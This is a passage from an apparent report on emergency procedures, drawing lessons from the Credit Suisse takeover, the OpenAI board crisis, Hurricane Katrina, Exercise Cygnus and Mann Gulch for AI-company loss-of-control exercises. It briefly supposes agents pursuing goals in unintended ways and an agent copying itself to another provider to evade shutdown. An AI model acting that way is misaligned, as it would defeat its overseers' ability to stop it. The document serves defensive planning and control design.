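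IANS therefore recommends clear thresholds for when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, along with exercises about agents that pursue a legitimate goal in unintended ways. A company could test whether these measures help by adapting the trial of night-rota engineers described earlier to the decision of 27 June. Half of the engineers would get a written threshold and a practice session, and all of them would later face an ambiguous alert from a hacking test. The details would have to differ from OpenAI's case, since most security engineers now know how it ended. Some of the alerts should also be harmless, because otherwise engineers could score perfectly by stopping every test.

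## Why rehearsed procedures are set aside in real crises, and when that is right

People set aside prepared plans for several reasons, and more practice removes only some of them. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a plan ready to sign for the failure of the bank Credit Suisse, but they arranged a takeover instead because they thought it was safer. British officials rehearsed a pandemic and American officials rehearsed a hurricane, but neither group had finished the follow-up work when the real one arrived. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its clear power to dismiss the chief executive, but pressure from staff and investors reversed the result within five days.

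### A plan that was ready to sign

Credit Suisse was one of about 30 banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on a method called resolution for handling such a failure. A regulator takes charge of the bank, keeps its essential services running, and makes shareholders and lenders bear the losses so that taxpayers don't have to. For Credit Suisse, the Swiss regulator FINMA planned a "bail-in", which would wipe out the shareholders and turn more than 50 billion francs of the bank's debt into new shares.

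FINMA prepared thoroughly, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. FINMA began intensive meetings with foreign regulators in the summer of 2022. That November it tested the emergency plan by valuing Credit Suisse with live data. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) describes this exercise as successful and useful. By Saturday 18 March 2023 the foreign regulators had near-final documents, and FINMA had asked a possible new chief executive whether he would take the job. The order was ready for signature that evening.

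On Sunday the government announced instead that UBS, the country's other global bank, would take over Credit Suisse. Shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, although a bail-in would have left them with nothing. Holders of one class of risky bonds lost about 16 billion francs in face value. The government also promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets, once UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion.

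The authorities had serious reasons to avoid a bail-in. Several American banks had just run into trouble, and the Swiss feared that imposing losses on so many bondholders could spread the panic. They also doubted that new capital would restore the trust of customers, who had withdrawn more than 100 billion francs the previous autumn. With a takeover, everyone would know by Monday morning who was backing the bank. A bail-in also carried legal risks, since staff at the US securities regulator thought a bank would struggle to compile the required disclosures over a weekend.

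Not everyone shared these fears. Foreign regulators told the Financial Stability Board that they were ready to support the bail-in and confident it could be done. Most people interviewed by a Swiss expert group thought a global crisis much less likely than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did. But the Parliamentary Investigation Committee found that the Swiss authorities believed their foreign counterparts wanted a quick merger and expected a financial meltdown if Credit Suisse went into liquidation. The committee judged the takeover appropriate. That August, UBS gave up the government's guarantee without having used it.

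The Financial Stability Board concluded that the international method was sound, because it had given the Swiss a workable alternative. But the board wrote the standard it was judging, and nobody has yet seen whether a bail-in of a bank this size would calm its customers. The plan was still useful as a fallback, because on Sunday morning officials had the papers to wind up Credit Suisse and could tell its chairman that this would happen if the bank rejected the deal.

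The main problem was that the rehearsed scenario differed from the event. FINMA had prepared to recapitalise the bank on its own. Because of the bank's size and complexity, FINMA had not actively planned to sell it as part of a resolution. In a passage that the economist Niepelt quotes, the inquiry also criticises Swiss emergency rules for focusing too heavily on Switzerland.

A better exercise would have offered the players a buyer and had them say what evidence would make them abandon the prepared plan. It could also have had each of them write down, without conferring, what they would do if the sale collapsed. FINMA says it would have gone ahead with the bail-in, but the Parliamentary Investigation Committee couldn't establish what the authorities as a whole would have done. Nationalisation, a forced sale and bankruptcy were all still possible, and the authorities apparently hadn't agreed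 on a second choice.

Even the bail-in needed an emergency decree, because Switzerland had no permanent legal arrangement for the state to guarantee large loans to a failing bank, and no exercise could have supplied one. The Financial Stability Board had recommended such an arrangement in 2016, and the Swiss regulator and central bank had wanted one by 2018, but the government settled on the main features only in spring 2022. An AI company has the same problem if its procedure calls for cutting off one dangerous function but its engineers have built only a switch that turns off the whole model.

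### Leaders who can change the rules

A merger normally needs the shareholders' consent. The Swiss government suspended that requirement by decree because it wanted certainty before the markets opened. According to Bluewin's *Parliamentary commission calls for lessons to be learned from emergency merger* (2024), the inquiry found the use of emergency law lawful. The government had the authority to override the ordinary rule, so denying shareholders a vote was not a bypass.

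Rehearsal can't prevent this, because people who know a rule may still have the power to replace it. But the Swiss ministers couldn't do everything alone. They needed a committee of parliament to approve the state's guarantees, which it did at 5.47 on Sunday afternoon. UBS's directors had to agree to the merger, and the ministers had to defend it in public that evening.

Their record-keeping was weaker. Nobody took minutes of the senior crisis committee's meetings between 17 and 19 March. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee found this understandable, but it made some decisions hard to trace. The first emergency ordinance took effect on Thursday evening, but the government didn't publish it until Sunday. There was a case for waiting, because early publication might have frightened depositors. Minutes could have been kept secret, so the same concern doesn't justify failing to take them.

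Some important conversations also took place outside the agreed crisis structure. From October 2022, the finance minister and the head of the central bank held what officials called "non-meetings" with Credit Suisse's chairman. FINMA attended only three, complaining that nobody was making binding demands of the bank. It wasn't told about some of the others. One meeting was useful because it established early that UBS might be willing to buy Credit Suisse. The inquiry still thought the format contributed little overall, and recommended connecting such talks to the authorities' regular work.

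A chief executive who finds the emergency procedure inconvenient may announce a new one at midnight, or settle the matter in a private call. Planners can include this in an exercise so that players at least learn to recognise it. The chief executive declares the two-signature rule suspended, and the evaluators see whether any players ask who has the authority to suspend it, and whom the players tell.

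Against a determined chief executive, a company needs restart software that insists on both signatures, like the software the invented company ordered after its exercise. It also needs two other protections:

- Only the board should be able to amend the emergency procedure during an emergency, and any amendment should lapse after, say, seven days.
- The system should notify a named board member automatically whenever someone waives a safeguard, so that the notice doesn't depend on the person waiving it.

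These controls can also obstruct a good decision. If the second signatory is unconscious, the company needs another way to restart a service that a hospital depends on. A board member could supply the missing approval, provided the company has tested whether that person can be reached at night. An engineer with full administrative access may be able to get around the software, so someone outside the team should receive its logs.

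### Pressure that an exercise leaves out

In November 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote on who ran the company. On Friday 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. By Monday Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Late Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

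Nobody had to break a rule for this to happen, since employees may resign, Microsoft may hire them, and the directors agreed to the settlement. The case therefore differs from a bypass, but it shows that a formal power may achieve little if the people affected by a decision refuse to accept it. Mira Murati, the board's first interim chief executive, signed the employees' letter, as did Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman.

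The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI, which published a summary in March 2024. The review found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. The directors had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and hadn't expected to destabilise the company. According to the summary, concerns about product safety did not cause the dispute. A board that needed to remove a chief executive over safety could face the same pressure, even if some people see this reversal as a healthy correction of a hasty decision.

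A tabletop exercise would probably have helped with some of this. The facilitator could have asked who would call Microsoft, what the directors would tell staff on the first evening, and who would run the company if the interim chief executive sided with the old one. If the directors had no answers, they might have prepared better or chosen a less drastic step.

The fear of losing the company would have been much harder to rehearse. Many employees were loyal to Altman and also had a lot of money at stake, because they had reportedly been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In an exercise, a director can read that 700 people are about to resign and calmly vote to continue. She might vote differently after a weekend of calls from colleagues and investors, when the company seems about to disappear.

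A board can reduce the pressure by preparing for it outside exercises. It can hire its own lawyers and communications staff, agree on a successor who accepts the job in advance, and keep investors informed about what would lead it to intervene. It should also have powers short of dismissing the chief executive, such as blocking one release or keeping one model switched off for a week, so that it can act on a safety concern without asking employees to choose between the chief executive and the directors. The board may still lose a dispute with the whole staff, but fewer of its decisions will lead to one.

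### Fixes that arrive too late

In 2004, officials from 50 organisations spent five days in Louisiana working on an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) describes a scenario in which floodwater topped the levees around New Orleans, more than a million people evacuated, and the storm destroyed at least 500,000 buildings. Hurricane Katrina struck about a year later. The Senate's report *Hurricane Katrina* found that Pam had foreshadowed most of Katrina's effects. FEMA had warned in its slides that Katrina might be worse than Pam.

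Officials couldn't blame a badly chosen scenario this time, and they had no finished plan to set aside. The contractor IEM testified that the Pam exercise was meant to drive the writing of plans. Drafts began to appear early in 2005 but were incomplete when Katrina arrived. According to *Hurricane Katrina*, some officials used ideas from the drafts anyway, with some success, but many of Pam's warnings had no adequate follow-up. The House Select Committee wrote of a "vast divide between policy creation and policy implementation".

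In October 2016, more than three years before the Covid-19 pandemic, over 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in 2024, recounts that the exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's plans and capabilities weren't sufficient for a severe pandemic. When senior ministers and officials discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, nobody mentioned that conclusion. The government set up a board to carry out the work, but it didn't meet for a year from November 2018. In June 2020, several months into the pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

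Officials had moved staff onto preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Some ministers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that this had helped, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra people and improved its stocks of medicines. The inquiry accepted that there were benefits, but found that the work on Cygnus would have missed its deadline anyway.

Finishing the list would still have left a large gap, because the Cygnus scenario began in the seventh week of its fictional pandemic and players had no chance to practise stopping the virus early. A smaller exercise eight months before, on the respiratory disease MERS, had produced a recommendation to study quarantine and self-isolation, but the health department never assigned its 12 actions to anyone. Mass testing, lockdowns and large-scale contact tracing went unrehearsed, and the government had to make policy on them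 during the emergency.

Participants in Cygnus also neglected the written plans, even without the pressure of a real crisis, and relied on what they remembered of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Swine flu had been mild for most people, so these memories probably made a severe pandemic seem more manageable than it would be. An evaluator at an AI company should notice if nobody opens the procedure during an exercise, even when the players make good decisions.

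Later exercises can expose unfinished work by starting with it. If the company still lacks the alarm it promised after the last exercise, the facilitator can open the next one with a switch that fails silently. That shows the delay to the executives who allowed it, but they still have to give the engineers time to build the alarm. The company can create that time by making the most serious fixes a condition of the next major release, so that the head of engineering no longer has to choose between the release and the alarm.

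Publishing exercise reports may also help. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. Britain's Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation had gone to court. The association's chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning. An AI company has better reasons to keep its weaknesses secret, but the cloud provider that would have to cut off a runaway model needs to see the parts of the report that concern it.

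### How a completed exercise can reassure people too much

Matt Hancock, who became Britain's health secretary in 2018, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he had heard about Cygnus and the board following it up. "I found that reassuring," he said, because there was a structure in place to do the work. But the board had stopped meeting within months of his taking office. A busy minister could easily take a board and a list of lessons as evidence of progress. The inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become an end in themselves.

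In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that promise control over disasters that organisations have little experience of and may be unable to control. His examples included plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident and surviving a nuclear war. He argued that such plans mainly help organisations persuade the public, and often themselves, that the danger is manageable.

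An organisation can also make a plan look realistic by rehearsing only the parts that work. Suppose an AI company's loss-of-control plan assumes that engineers can shut down every copy of a model. Each year the engineers practise shutting down 20 cooperative agents, and the board reads that the exercise was a success. The company hasn't learned whether it could shut down an agent that has copied itself to another provider's computers, but the board feels safer and may approve a riskier release.

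A plan can go unused without being a fantasy in Clarke's sense. FINMA had valued Credit Suisse twice, drafted the order and sent it to the regulators who would have had to recognise it, and other people could check each of these steps. A plan deserves more suspicion if it depends on staff, equipment or cooperation that nobody has counted or asked for. Britain's pandemic plans, for example, involved moving hospital patients into care homes that weren't ready for them.

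An exercise can counter false assurance if the planners keep increasing the difficulty until the procedure fails. They might find that one engineer can stop 40 agents in nine minutes but loses track at 200. Telling a board that the procedure fails somewhere between 40 and 200 agents is more useful than telling it that the team passed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that outside experts challenge the planning of exercises by asking awkward "what if" questions, which employees may be reluctant to ask.

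Finding the limit doesn't remove it, so a company that can't control a few hundred agents should run fewer until it can. The board can insist on this by asking what the largest emergency is that the company has shown it can handle, and comparing that with what it is about to release.

### When improvising saves people

Trying to reduce improvisation may be a mistake, because improvising sometimes saves people when the procedure would not. On 5 August 1949, a wildfire in Mann Gulch, Montana, cut off 16 firefighters from the river and drove them up a steep, grassy slope. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, told them to drop their tools. He then lit a second fire in front of him and lay down in its ashes while the main fire passed around him. He had not learned this in training. He called to the others to join him, but they ran on. Two reached safety over the ridge, and 13 died.

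In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that the men in the disaster had lost any shared understanding of what was happening and had stopped acting as a crew with a leader. To someone fleeing a fire, an order to walk into another one made no sense. Dodge's invention was brilliant, but it saved only him. A crew that knew him better, or had practised following strange orders, might have trusted him enough to stop. Firefighters have since studied the escape fire in training, so they can now rehearse what Dodge improvised.

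New York after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a more encouraging example. The city's emergency operations centre was in 7 World Trade Center. Staff had to evacuate that morning, and the building collapsed in the afternoon. Within days they had built a new centre on a pier on the Hudson River. *Elements of Resilience After the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003), by the disaster researchers James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, describes how they did it. The pier was available partly because the city had planned to hold an exercise there on 12 September. Meanwhile, ferries, tugs and private boats carried hundreds of thousands of people away from Lower Manhattan, although nobody had planned an evacuation on that scale.

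Kendra and Wachtendorf see improvising as compatible with preparing. New York City's emergency operations staff lost their building on September 11, 2001, but they still knew each other, understood what an operations centre had to do, and had worked together in exercises and earlier emergencies. The boat crews who evacuated Lower Manhattan were also doing familiar work, though they hadn't combined it in that way before. An AI company that lost its usual control system would similarly depend on engineers who understood how the system's parts fitted together.

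These stories can make improvising look more reliable than it is. Researchers want to study famous successes, and someone who improvises and quietly makes things worse may never attract a study. Neither case includes a comparison with similar people who followed a plan. The firefighters and boat crews also wanted the same thing as the people they were helping, unlike an executive who wants to skip a safety review.

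David Mendonça argues in his work on the response to the 2001 attack, including *Decision Support for Improvisation in Response to Extreme Events* (2007), that people need to improvise when no planned procedure fits the situation, or when they can't carry out the one that does. Dodge had no procedure for a fire he couldn't outrun. New York's staff had a procedure for an operations centre but couldn't follow it because the building was gone. The relief engineer in the invented exercise had no need to improvise when he reopened the gateway on the chief executive's order, because he had a procedure that fitted and a colleague who could have signed.

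### Practising improvisation within limits

A company can let people improvise within fixed limits. An engineer whose shutdown switch has failed may try anything reasonable to stop the agents, but she still has to tell somebody what she is doing, avoid destroying evidence, and get a second signature before turning anything back on.

To rehearse setting a procedure aside, the planners take away something it depends on. Mendonça and his colleagues did the same in simulated emergencies, where groups had to find another way because expected resources were unavailable. At the invented AI company, the gateway might fail to close while the only engineer who knows its software is away. The players could cut the network connection, revoke the agents' credentials or ask the cloud provider to stop the machines. An evaluator would score whether the method could work, whether the players noticed its side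 effects, and whether they kept to the limits, with no extra credit for using the expected method.

Players need a wide choice of methods, but they shouldn't leave believing that every rule is optional. A good session therefore includes one obstacle that calls for improvisation and one inconvenience that players should accept. For instance, the second signatory might take 20 minutes to answer while the model is safely switched off, in which case the players should wait. Players who have just worked around the broken gateway may be tempted to bypass the signature too.

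The Manchester interviews offer some support for this approach, since staff who had learned the system's limits in an exercise were more willing to adapt their usual practice. But Weick, Kendra and Wachtendorf didn't compare people who had practised improvising with people who hadn't. A company should treat the approach as promising and can test it with little effort by giving two shifts the same unexpected obstacle after only one has practised improvising.

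### Judging a departure afterwards

Reviewers need a way to judge a departure without relying on how it turned out. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. **Was it necessary?** No procedure fitted, or people couldn't carry out the one that did in time, and a smaller departure wouldn't have worked.
2. **Was it declared?** The person told those affected and the people responsible, at the time or as soon as it was safe.
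3. **Was it limited in time?** It had an end, after which the ordinary rule returned.
4. **Was it reversible?** Others could undo it if it proved mistaken.
5. **Was it reviewed?** Someone who hadn't taken the decision examined it, with enough of a record to do so.

The table applies them to the Credit Suisse takeover and to two departures from procedure in the invented Friday exercise. In one, the head of security saved only the most important logs before repairs began. In the other, he had investigators borrow an unfiltered test account.

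| Question | Credit Suisse takeover | Saving only some logs | Borrowing the test account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary? | Disputed, because a prepared alternative existed | Yes, since saving everything would have taken until Sunday | Partly, since the waiver rules were unworkable that night |
| Declared? | Yes, though the government published one ordinance three days late | Yes, in the log | No |
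| Limited in time? | The state's loans and guarantee ended by August, but the merger is permanent | Yes, it covered one set of repairs | No |
| Reversible? | No | No, since the other logs are gone | The access was, but not any use already made of it |
| Reviewed? | Yes, by a parliamentary inquiry that held 79 hearings | Yes | Only because observers were watching |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a departure from procedure can be right even when it can't be undone. Saving only some logs was sensible though irreversible, and Dodge couldn't have put out his escape fire. An irreversible step needs better evidence that it was necessary and, if there is time, approval from more people. People can almost always say that they are departing from the procedure, so failing to do so should count heavily against them.

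Reviewers should also ask who created the need to set a procedure aside. By March 2023 the Swiss government needed an emergency decree to lend safely to Credit Suisse, partly because it had spent years putting off an ordinary law. An executive who does nothing about a slow review process for a year, then waives the review on the night of an emergency, may have made the right choice that night, but reviewers should also examine the year of inaction.

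The reviewers have to judge the decision on what people knew at the time, which is difficult once they know the outcome. They can give a colleague from another team the log up to the moment of the decision, without telling her the outcome, and ask what she would have done. If a release manager skipped the safety advisers and the model happened to be harmless, she may still say that he should have called them. The company should then record the release as a bypass. If she would have departed from the procedure in the same way, the company should change it before someone else has to depart from it.
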